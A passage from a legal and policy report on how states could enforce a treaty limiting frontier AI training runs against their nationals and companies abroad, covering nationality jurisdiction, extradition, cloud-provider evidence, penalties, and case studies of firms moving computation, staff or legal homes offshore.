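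Congress is also considering a blocking law, the GRANITE Act, which would forbid American courts to recognise or enforce any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). It would also remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them, according to a lawyer quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). The bill was still before both chambers in October. A limit on the size of training runs is not ordinarily considered a censorship law, but a developer might call an order to change what its model may say censorship, and Congress could extend a blocking law to AI rules with a short amendment.

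### Researchers under two criminal laws

When two states' laws conflict, a person cannot give up a nationality as easily as a company can restructure or leave a market. This matters for frontier AI because the field depends on people who have moved from one country to another.

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Across all countries, about two in five worked outside the country of their first degree, down from 55% in 2019. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had been at American institutions in 2019 were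 still at one.

None of these figures is based on citizenship. MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so someone who took that degree in Beijing and later became an American citizen still counts as Chinese, and an Indian who took a first degree at MIT counts as American. The sample also leaves out people whose employers keep their work secret, which is a growing problem for measuring frontier laboratories. Even if the true share of researchers working outside their country of nationality were half of MacroPolo's figure, a nationality clause would put about a fifth of researchers under a second criminal law.

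If China joined the treaty and the United States did not, a Chinese citizen who had long worked on AI training in California could find that her job had become a crime under Chinese law while remaining legal where she lives. She might not learn this until she visited China. If instead the United States joined and China did not, American territorial law would already cover her work, and a nationality clause would add nothing unless she moved.

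Dual nationals can face two states' nationality clauses on top of the law of the place where they work. A 1930 Hague convention confirms that each state may treat a dual national as its own. Some people hold a citizenship only because they were born during their mother's short stay abroad, and some states make renunciation slow or require official permission for it. To protect such people, a clause could exempt dual nationals who live abroad and have never lived in the prosecuting state as adults.

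A clause limited to nationals can also cover too few people. It would miss a permanent resident who leaves after twenty years as a researcher in the home state's laboratories, even though it covers a citizen who left as an infant. An AI law could follow the American export and investment rules and cover permanent residents for as long as they keep that status, which they can give up if they plan to stay abroad.

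The law on notice is stricter than most emigrants would expect. A court fined Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, $60,000 for ignoring a summons to testify in the United States. The US Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1932, reasoning that a citizen abroad must still take notice of American laws that apply to him. But in Lambert v. California (1957), the Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the police under a city rule that she had no reason to know about.

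Training limits look more like the rule in Lambert than like a summons. An engineer who writes data-cleaning code may not know how large the run is, and the limit could change overnight under the MIRI draft. The offence should therefore require knowledge that the run is covered and unapproved. It should apply to people who direct or approve runs or supply their central methods. People already working abroad should also get several months to leave before the offence applies to them.

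A harder objection is that a government could use the clause against emigrants it dislikes. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of each of eight activists living abroad, and the authorities later cancelled several of their passports. The accusations did not involve AI, but a government could easily bring a vague charge of "assisting" a foreign training run against a researcher who had criticised it.

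China already tries to keep AI expertise at home. Decree 837 restricts transfers of technology, data and technical staff abroad (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). Since September 2026, China has also been able to stop its citizens from leaving if it finds that they broke technology export controls or threatened national security (ABC News, *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks*, 2026). According to the US warning, China has already restricted travel by AI executives and their families.

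A state can prosecute its emigrants for political reasons without a treaty, but a treaty would make those prosecutions look more legitimate and bring help from other states. Other parties might share evidence against an emigrant because the charge cited an offence they had all agreed on. The treaty should therefore define that offence narrowly, require each party to report every prosecution under the nationality clause with a summary of the technical evidence, and let other parties refuse assistance, including extradition, when the real motive appears to be political.

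### How far a common rule removes the conflict

Supporters of a treaty can reply that most of these problems disappear once states adopt the same rule. If the home state and the host state both ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, neither permits a run that the other forbids. The same is true of nerve agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Implementing the same treaty prevents conflict between two states' laws only as far as those laws match. A treaty limit is usually a minimum, as the D.C. Circuit said of the children's protocol in Park, so parties may set stricter ones. If one party set its own limit at 10^23 FLOP and applied it to nationals everywhere, its engineers working in another party's territory could commit a crime by doing what both the treaty and local law allowed. Two laws with the same threshold could still differ on whether to count several linked runs as one. A common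 limit on training also leaves data and secrecy laws in place, and these could keep a regulator from getting the logs it needs from a lawful run.

The following example, which again comes from no draft treaty, deals with those gaps.

> **Illustration 5 (conflicts between parties).** No Party shall apply limits stricter than this treaty's to its own nationals or companies on another Party's territory. No Party shall prevent a person from giving records of a covered activity to the Party responsible for supervising it. No Party shall try a person whom another Party has finally convicted or acquitted for the same conduct, unless the first proceedings were meant to shield that person.

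Governments would probably resist the second sentence most, because training records can reveal trade secrets and sometimes military secrets. They might accept it if the records went only to named inspectors, or if the technical body received only the totals needed to check a run's size. The exception in the last sentence deals with token trials, which a government could otherwise stage to protect a favoured company's executives.

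The clause does not bind non-parties, and under the MIRI draft nearly every country would at first be a non-party. In most cases a company could obey its home state's ban by staying out of those countries. If it is already operating in one when the host state orders a training run or withholds the records, it should get only the limited excuse suggested earlier for parents of foreign subsidiaries.

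## Enforcing the law against people and firms abroad

Even if the home state's statute plainly covers a company that rents chips abroad, officials still have to learn of the training run, prove it happened, bring someone before a court, win the case and collect the penalty. They can do most of this in the home state if the company's staff, records and money are there. If those are in the host state, officials need help from a foreign government that may have wanted the run to go ahead.

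### Detection and evidence

A state can look for signs of a foreign training run without the host country's permission. It can require its companies to report such runs, check their accounts for large payments to data centres, and question their engineers on its own territory. It can also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and people abroad can qualify. An AI regulator could offer the same to a technician in the host country.

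Cloud providers hold some of the best evidence. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the billing and technical data that providers already have could probably show whether a customer is training a model or only using one, and how much computation the work has taken. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not confirm what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Their records would therefore support a charge of exceeding a FLOP limit much better than a charge of careless testing.

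If the provider is a company from the home state, officials can demand the records even when the servers are abroad. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. If the provider is a host-state firm, prosecutors need mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. They send a request through their central authority, usually in the justice ministry. The host state's central authority checks the request against local law and the treaty governing such requests, and then local police or a court obtains the evidence.

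This process is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would finish in 58 days. Keeping a copy of the logs in the home country avoids the wait. The statute could also let a regulator presume, in civil proceedings, that a run exceeded the limit if the company cannot produce its logs. A criminal court could not rely so heavily on that presumption, because prosecutors must prove guilt.

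### Arrest and extradition

If a suspect is abroad, the home state has to ask the host state to extradite them, meaning surrender them for trial. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both states (dual criminality), so a host state where the training run was legal would refuse. They also require the offence to carry a minimum penalty. Under the European Convention on Extradition of 1957, both states must be able to punish the act with at least a year in prison, so a statute that provided only for fines would not support a request.

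Under Article 7 of the European convention, a state may refuse to extradite someone for an offence committed outside the requesting state if its own law would not cover the same kind of offence committed abroad. Suppose an American engineer directs a banned run in a non-party state and then changes planes in a country whose extradition treaty with the United States has a similar rule. That country could ban such runs on its own soil and still refuse a US request because its ban does not apply abroad. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to require all parties to cover their nationals abroad, since each party's law would then support the others' extradition requests.

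A treaty can also prevent disputes between its parties over dual criminality. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention treats the requirement as met when a request concerns an offence within the convention. Under Article 10, a party that refuses to extradite someone solely because they are its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors.

That rule matters because many states do not extradite their citizens. If one of their citizens directs a banned run in another party's territory and then flies home, the state where the run took place cannot get the suspect back. Without nationality jurisdiction, the suspect's own state may lack the power to try them. The United States and China, the founding parties in the MIRI draft, have no extradition treaty with each other, and Chinese law bars extraditing Chinese citizens. Each would have to rely on the other to prosecute its own citizens.

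A state that has the power to prosecute does not always use it. In 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians under the Chemical Weapons Act over the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. They did not ask Russia to extradite the men because its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention required Russia to make such an attack a crime for its citizens anywhere, but Russia denied involvement and did not try the men.

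There seems to be no well-known case of a state using its chemical weapons statute to prosecute a citizen for an act abroad. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq the raw material for mustard gas in the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. He moved to Baghdad after the United States tried to extradite him from Italy in 1989, and returned to the Netherlands only after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes, but the courts convicted him only of complicity in war crimes. His final sentence, in 2009, was sixteen and a half years.

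A more recent fugitive, Jald Jensen, stayed away for about as long. He was a sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Oklahoma that settled an American foreign-bribery case in March 2012 and agreed to pay $11.8 million. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) follows the four BizJet executives whose charges the Justice Department announced in 2013. Two had pleaded guilty in January 2012, and the third did so in 2014, after an arrest in Amsterdam. Interpol and Panama's border service caught Jensen, the fourth, in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty that October, more than fourteen years after the company settled.

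Cases like these probably deter people who want to go home or travel freely. An engineer who is content to stay in the host state has much less to fear, and prosecutors may be unable to hold a trial in the engineer's absence. In Crosby v. United States (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a federal trial may not begin if the defendant is absent. Some European countries allow such trials, but a conviction alone does not put an absent defendant in prison.

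### What the home state can do to its own company

A company cannot be arrested, and its home state seldom needs another government's help to punish it. The clearest example is Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up that wanted to launch four communications satellites, each a quarter of the size of a standard small "cubesat". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, dismissed the application because it doubted that anyone could track objects so small. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* recounts that Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. Fortune (2018) called it the first company to launch satellites without any government's authorisation.

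The FCC first used its control over future licences. Serafini (2018) emailed Swarm that March, in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, to say that the agency had withdrawn another of the company's permits for review while it assessed whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence. Swarm could not ignore this because it planned a constellation of 100 satellites. In December it agreed to pay $900,000, accept closer oversight and notify the FCC before launches for three years.

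The FCC did not need India's help, but it could rely on more than Swarm's nationality. TelecomLead's *Swarm to pay $900,000 fine for launching satellites* reports that the company had also sent signals between the satellites and ground stations in the U.S. state of Georgia for over a week. A developer that trained a model abroad, kept it there and sent no data home would have no such link to its home country, so that country would depend more on the wording of the nationality rule.

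The penalty was small. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, the FCC commissioner wrote that it was probably too low to deter anyone and that he expected the bad press to do more. The fine suggested earlier, of up to twice the cost of the training run, would be more likely to deter a frontier developer.

An AI developer's home state can also put pressure on it without imposing fines. The state can suspend the developer's licence to train at home, cancel its government contracts or refuse export licences for more chips. British courts can disqualify a person from running companies for up to 15 years. A court can also order the parent company and its directors to stop a training run abroad, and punish them for contempt at home if they disobey. Such an order is the most useful of these powers while the run is still in progress.

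These measures work only while the company has something to lose at home. A developer could sell its domestic assets and move its managers abroad before starting a training run. The statute should therefore require companies to report planned foreign runs in advance, and let a court freeze a company's assets when there is good evidence that it is preparing a banned run.

### The record on foreign bribery

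Foreign bribery cases provide the best statistics on how often states act against their own people and companies for conduct linked to other countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects reports from the parties to its Anti-Bribery Convention. Its *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that the parties convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings between 1999 and the end of 2024, and imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil cases.

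Sixteen of the 46 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had never sanctioned anyone for foreign bribery. That is an improvement on the end of 2017, when 21 of 44 had not, according to the OECD's *2017 Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2018). But across all parties, new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

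The figures do not measure nationality jurisdiction alone, because executives often approve a bribe or send the money from home, which lets prosecutors rely on territorial jurisdiction instead. Nobody knows how many bribes went undetected, so a party with no sanctions may have few offenders, although that is unlikely to be true of all sixteen such parties.

The largest cases involve several governments. The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) counts 31 bribery schemes since 2008 that two or more countries resolved together. Twelve countries sanctioned at least 74 companies, for a total of more than $33.7 billion, or roughly $1.1 billion a scheme. All but one of the 114 resolutions were settlements without a full trial. A settlement lets the authorities agree on timing and divide the penalty, which is hard for courts in different countries to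 do.

Since 2019, nearly 86% of jointly resolved bribery cases have included the country whose officials took the bribes. That country has reasons to help, since it is a victim of the crime and receives money. The OECD estimates that such countries were allocated $12.6 billion from the joint resolutions. A non-party to the AI treaty that hosts a training run has the opposite incentive, because it gains from the investment and may see no harm in the run. Offering it a share of any fine might help, but probably not if the data centre is worth more to it.

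Enforcement also depends on the home state's politics. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the American foreign-bribery law, citing the country's economic and national security. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids parties to let "considerations of national economic interest" influence such cases. Other parties raised concerns at a meeting the next month (OECD 2025) but could not make American prosecutors act. The Justice Department resolved only two corporate foreign-bribery cases in 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, though most existing prosecutions of individuals continued.

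The United States had long been the convention's most active enforcer. An AI treaty would depend even more on one or two governments, because few states have frontier developers. If the American government stopped enforcing the limits against American companies, no other party could fill most of the gap.

### Foreign firms with no local assets

A regulator can have jurisdiction over a foreign firm but be unable to collect a fine from it, as happened with Clearview AI. The New York company copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. Regulators in five European countries found that it had broken data protection law and fined it.

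| Regulator | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Appeal over jurisdiction |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Still unpaid in 2025 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No challenge by the company |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

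The fines in the four EU countries total about €96 million. noyb, an Austrian privacy group that campaigns against Clearview, says the company has ignored them. Even notifying the company has been difficult. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that an Italian commissioner was working with American authorities to notify it of a fine imposed three years earlier.

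Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). That is largely correct in practice, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines, although they enforce many foreign judgments in private disputes. The EU solved the same problem between its members with a 2005 law that requires them to recognise each other's financial penalties. An AI treaty could also solve it, but only between the treaty's parties.

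The British case has so far been about jurisdiction alone. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no power to act against Clearview. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The higher tribunal held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign police and government agencies did not put the company beyond British law. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days from 19 October 2026. If Clearview loses, the first tribunal must still decide whether the company broke the law.

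The argument about foreign clients could easily return in an AI case, for example if a company that trained a model for a non-party's army claimed that regulating the company would interfere with that state. Rijo reports that Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, answered that only governments can claim such protection. An implementing law could settle this by exempting foreign states but not their contractors.

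A fine may remain unpaid even when the state can enforce it against the company. Ireland's data regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026) explains that a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Google, Meta and TikTok have offices, staff and revenue in Ireland, so the state can expect to collect whatever amount is upheld on appeal.

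Italy acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek by restricting its access to the Italian market rather than fining it. In January 2025 the data protection authority asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could often still use it.

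DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had opened a case because the chatbot did not clearly warn users that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. This suggests that a foreign developer may negotiate when it wants to keep its users and the demand is modest. It does not show that DeepSeek would accept inspectors, because adding a warning costs far less than changing how a company trains its models. Clearview, by contrast, told the Dutch regulator that it served only agencies outside the EU, which left Europe with little to offer it or withhold from it.

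### Duties on cloud and chip suppliers

A home state can regulate some training runs abroad through cloud suppliers. If an American cloud company owns the foreign data centre, the United States can order it to check customers, keep records and cut off a run that exceeds the limit. Heim and colleagues find these measures technically feasible, though they warn that customers may try to disguise their work. They also want the duties to cover developers that own their data centres, so that a company could not avoid the rules by using its own.

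Providers' duties would have to suit the threshold. The twenty thousand chips in the earlier example pass 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so a monthly report would arrive weeks too late. Under the MIRI limit, the provider would need to identify the customer and see an approval before switching on the chips. Weekly reports could be enough for a limit of 10^26. A developer could also divide a run among several providers, each of which would see only its own share. The regulator would then have to add up the shares, which requires providers to identify customers in a common way.

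The United States took a first step in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The order, which Ansari lists as revoked, would not have required a provider to report an American developer that used the provider's data centre abroad. A treaty law would need to cover domestic customers as well.

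If the host state's own firm runs the data centre, the home state has less power. It can forbid its chipmakers to sell the firm replacement chips or provide software support, but it cannot normally switch off chips the firm already has. Such a sanction would affect the firm's future purchases more than a run already under way.

### Whether a state can keep track of researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. A group that size seems easy to monitor. A government could certainly keep a list of them, using names supplied by employers, and require the people on it to report a new job abroad, much as some former officials must.

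A list of names does not show what the people on it are doing. A researcher who moves to Dubai to work on weather forecasting could advise a banned project by video call in the evening. Many people on the list would be foreign citizens, who have no obligations to their former host country once they leave. The most important people are also hard to identify in advance, because companies keep much of their research secret and a junior engineer may make a major discovery within a year.

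If AI systems automate AI research, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, fewer people would be critical, but a single defector with a capable model could do more harm. Prosecuting more than a few researchers would also be a large undertaking. Over a quarter of a century, all the parties to the bribery convention have together sanctioned 752 individuals in criminal proceedings, roughly as many people as are in the group MIRI considers critical.

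It would be more practical to monitor only the people who approve or direct covered runs. Companies know who these people are, their signatures appear on contracts and applications, and there are few enough of them to interview when they leave. The draft also relies on whistleblowers, who are more likely than a register to reveal a secret project. Monitoring all 5,000 would intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong, and might lead some to emigrate.

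### Criminal and administrative penalties

Administrative penalties are faster than criminal ones. A regulator can usually impose them without proving intent beyond reasonable doubt, and they also work in countries such as Germany that do not hold companies criminally liable.

States can seldom enforce regulatory fines abroad. Most legal assistance treaties cover only criminal cases, and no state extradites a person over an unpaid regulatory fine. Securities regulators have partly filled the gap in legal assistance through a worldwide agreement to share evidence. AI regulators could do the same, though such an agreement would not help with arrests.

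Clearview's opponents have turned to criminal law for this reason. In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to act against the company and its managers, who could face prison. The EU's data protection regulation lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. A criminal case would let prosecutors use arrest warrants across the EU, so an executive might have to avoid travelling there. The Dutch regulator has considered penalising the directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties*.

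An implementing law should provide for both administrative fines and criminal penalties. Fines should cover companies' failures to report and ordinary licensing breaches. Knowingly directing a banned run should be a crime with a maximum sentence well above one year, so that it meets the usual threshold for extradition. Prosecutors would seldom use the criminal offence, but without it the most serious offenders could escape punishment by leaving the country.

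### Who is within reach

A state can most easily enforce its law against firms that have assets at home. It can investigate them, fine them and threaten their licences without another state's consent. Most of today's leading AI developers have assets at home, in the United States or China. The main risk is that the home government will choose not to act, as the United States did when it paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law.

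The state can prosecute individuals who expect to return, but it may have to wait a decade for them, so a prosecution will rarely stop the run in question. The threat of prosecution could still deter an executive with a house, a family and a career at home, especially if many other countries would arrest them. It will have little effect on someone who has settled permanently in the host state.

Foreign firms that need a party's market are harder to reach. The party can block their sales and press app stores or cloud companies to drop them, but it can rarely collect a fine, and a firm can choose to give up the market instead of complying. If a foreign developer has no assets or customers in the party's territory and trains in a non-party state on chips owned there, the party's courts can do almost nothing. Its government would have to rely on chip controls or on persuading the host state.

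## Whether extraterritorial rules stop training runs from moving abroad

A developer has a reason to move if its home state can easily punish it. It can move its computation, staff, legal home or finished weights, and the costs of these moves differ widely. No government has yet capped the size of training runs, so the evidence on offshoring must come from export controls, copyright, tax and seabed mining.

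### Computation: Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Moving the computation takes the least effort, because engineers can operate rented chips abroad without leaving their own country. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did little to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips elsewhere. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing described a common compromise, "train abroad, infer at home", in which companies sent heavy training work to foreign data centres and kept the lighter work of answering users' requests in China. According to the magazine, most such rentals broke no American law, because the export rules restricted where the physical chips went, and the chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

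The American government did not always consider the practice lawful. In July a White House official said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", but Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

Data centres in the region have grown fast. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures cited by Caijing. That total includes American and local customers, and the Chinese customers had several reasons to be there. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) lists land, electricity and a foothold in growing digital markets. An industry expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely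 Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* says the Chinese companies were motivated by demand from local e-commerce and the American chip ban.

These companies went abroad to get chips that a foreign government kept from them, not to escape a Chinese limit on training. The episode is therefore good evidence that computation can move quickly, but we can learn little from it about whether a home state could have prevented the move.

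A US rule issued by BIS took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round its chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

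The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, those chips would need about 15 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore makes a frontier run on rented chips impractical without a licence, but some smaller runs that the MIRI draft would ban remain practical.

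Companies reacted within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Wong's *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (2026) cites another report that banks had frozen billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centres with ties to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These reports cover barely two weeks and rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the halt in shipments may be temporary.

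A rule limited to Southeast Asia would probably have pushed some of the work to other regions. Moonshot had already asked European data centres about Nvidia chips, mainly for inference but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The November rule applies worldwide, so it formally covers those regions too. Heim and colleagues made a similar argument about duties on cloud providers in 2024, warning that AI work will migrate unless many countries adopt such oversight.

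Chinese companies also had time to prepare. In early November, some were trying to reserve foreign computing capacity before the United States could act, and traders were stockpiling restricted chips in China, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports. Developers would have even more warning of a treaty, which takes years to negotiate. An implementing law should therefore apply to training runs that start after the law takes effect, even if the developer signed the contract for the chips earlier.

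Few other governments could copy the American rule, because it depends on control over the chips. It also regulates Chinese customers but leaves American developers free to train abroad. It requires new licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, but generally exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. The export rules would therefore generally not stop an American laboratory from training in Malaysia to avoid a future American limit.

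### Weights: Getty Images v. Stability AI

The finished weights are even easier to move than the computation. A model with 10^12 parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. The November rule also removed the export-control category for AI model weights that BIS had created in the diffusion rule.

A British case shows how a territorial law can fail when a company trains a model abroad and brings only the weights into the country. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court in 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

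Getty still argued that the model itself was an illegal import, because British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work. In November 2025 the judge accepted that this rule could cover something intangible, such as a model. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they do not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over images that reproduced its watermarks. It later got permission to appeal against the copyright ruling.

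Stability used large clusters of chips where it could get them, and nothing in the case suggests that it trained abroad to avoid British copyright law. But the result was the same as if it had, because that law did not apply to the training even though a British company carried it out. A nationality rule would have covered the company wherever the chips were.

The ruling on imports also matters for market-access rules. Inspectors cannot normally tell from a model's weights whether the developer had a licence for the training run. A rule based on what a model contains could therefore let in a model from a banned run. The market-access clause in Illustration 4 avoids this because it is based on how the developer trained the model.

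### Staff and legal home: Manus

The AI start-up Manus moved its staff and its legal home out of China together. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by an American fund, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the move to American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. Manus was therefore giving up its Chinese nationality to escape another country's rule about Chinese companies.

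The move worked for a few months. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. After the investigation, China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta to reverse the purchase. From the start of June, Manus and its staff were barred from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. The founders were back in control by September, but the company's ownership was still unsettled, with Tencent under discussion as its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

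China undid the sale of Manus, a company based in Singapore, to the American company Meta. It relied on its export and investment rules, so it did not have to claim that Manus was still Chinese. It also had leverage over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024. A small state with the same laws would probably have had less success.

Manus's product runs largely on other companies' models, so no frontier training run moved with it. The case is better evidence of how a state can discourage companies from leaving. After August 2026, a Chinese founder considering a move to Singapore has to allow for the chance that Beijing will block the eventual sale. But China acted only after the company had moved, which would have been too late if the danger had been a training run.

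### Legal home alone: American inversions

Tax law provides the longest record of companies that changed nationality on paper. In a corporate inversion, an American company puts itself under a foreign parent, usually to pay less tax. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service listed 76 American companies that had inverted or planned to since 1983, 47 of them in the previous ten years. Managers often stayed where they were. The medical device maker Medtronic moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015, when it bought Covidien for about $50 billion, but its executives kept running it from Minnesota.

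Congress had tried to stop this in 2004 with a law that treats the new foreign parent as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders still own at least 80% of it and the group does little business in the parent's country. Companies adapted by merging with real foreign businesses large enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80%. Most of the deals on the 2014 list came after the law.

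Two later changes did more to curb inversions. In April 2016 the Treasury tightened its rules, which made leaving more expensive, and two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with the Irish company Allergan. Congress then made staying cheaper by cutting the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% starting in 2018, and inversions became rare.

The 76 inversions over three decades involved only a small share of American companies, more than 4,000 of which were listed on domestic stock exchanges in 2014. But frontier AI has so few developers that the departure of even one would matter.

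The headquarters test recommended earlier would still cover a company like Medtronic. An AI law could also borrow from the 2004 tax law and treat a company as a national for, say, five years after it leaves, if the same people still own most of it. The new home state might object, as Europeans did to the pipeline rules in 1982. The argument for still treating the company as a national would be strongest when it left shortly before a training run that its old home state had refused to license.

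### Choosing a non-party: The Metals Company

A company can also use the law of a country outside a treaty without giving up its nationality. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts deep-sea minerals beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, and a company needs sponsorship from a country in the convention to work in that area. The Metals Company, incorporated in Canada, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority missed a 2023 deadline for its rules on commercial mining, so the company could explore but had no clear way to start mining.

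The United States has never joined the convention. It has its own 1980 statute on deep-sea mining, and on 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. Five days later an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for a permit, and in January 2026 it filed for a larger area.

The American statute is a nationality rule. It bars American citizens and companies, including foreign companies that Americans control, from mining the deep seabed without an American licence, and it disclaims sovereignty over the seabed. Although the statute was written to restrain American companies, a foreign group used it to seek permission that the treaty body had not given. A state outside the AI treaty could similarly offer its own licence for large training runs to any developer that set up a local subsidiary.

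The parties to the convention have a legal answer, but a duty on parent companies has little value if the parent's home state does not want to enforce it. Article 139 makes each party responsible for ensuring that companies of its nationality, and those that it or its nationals effectively control, follow the seabed rules, so Canada could be expected to act against the parent. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were keeping to their obligations, but the company went ahead with its larger application.

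The comparison between the deep seabed and AI is limited because the seabed belongs to no state. A training run needs a host country with chips and electricity, and that country can be persuaded or pressed to join the treaty.

### A simple cost model

Whether a firm moves a training run abroad depends partly on what it would gain and lose. Let C be the compliance cost it saves by moving the run, and M the cost of the move. Under a territorial law, the firm moves if C is greater than M. With invented figures of C = $400 million and M = $150 million, it gains $250 million and moves.

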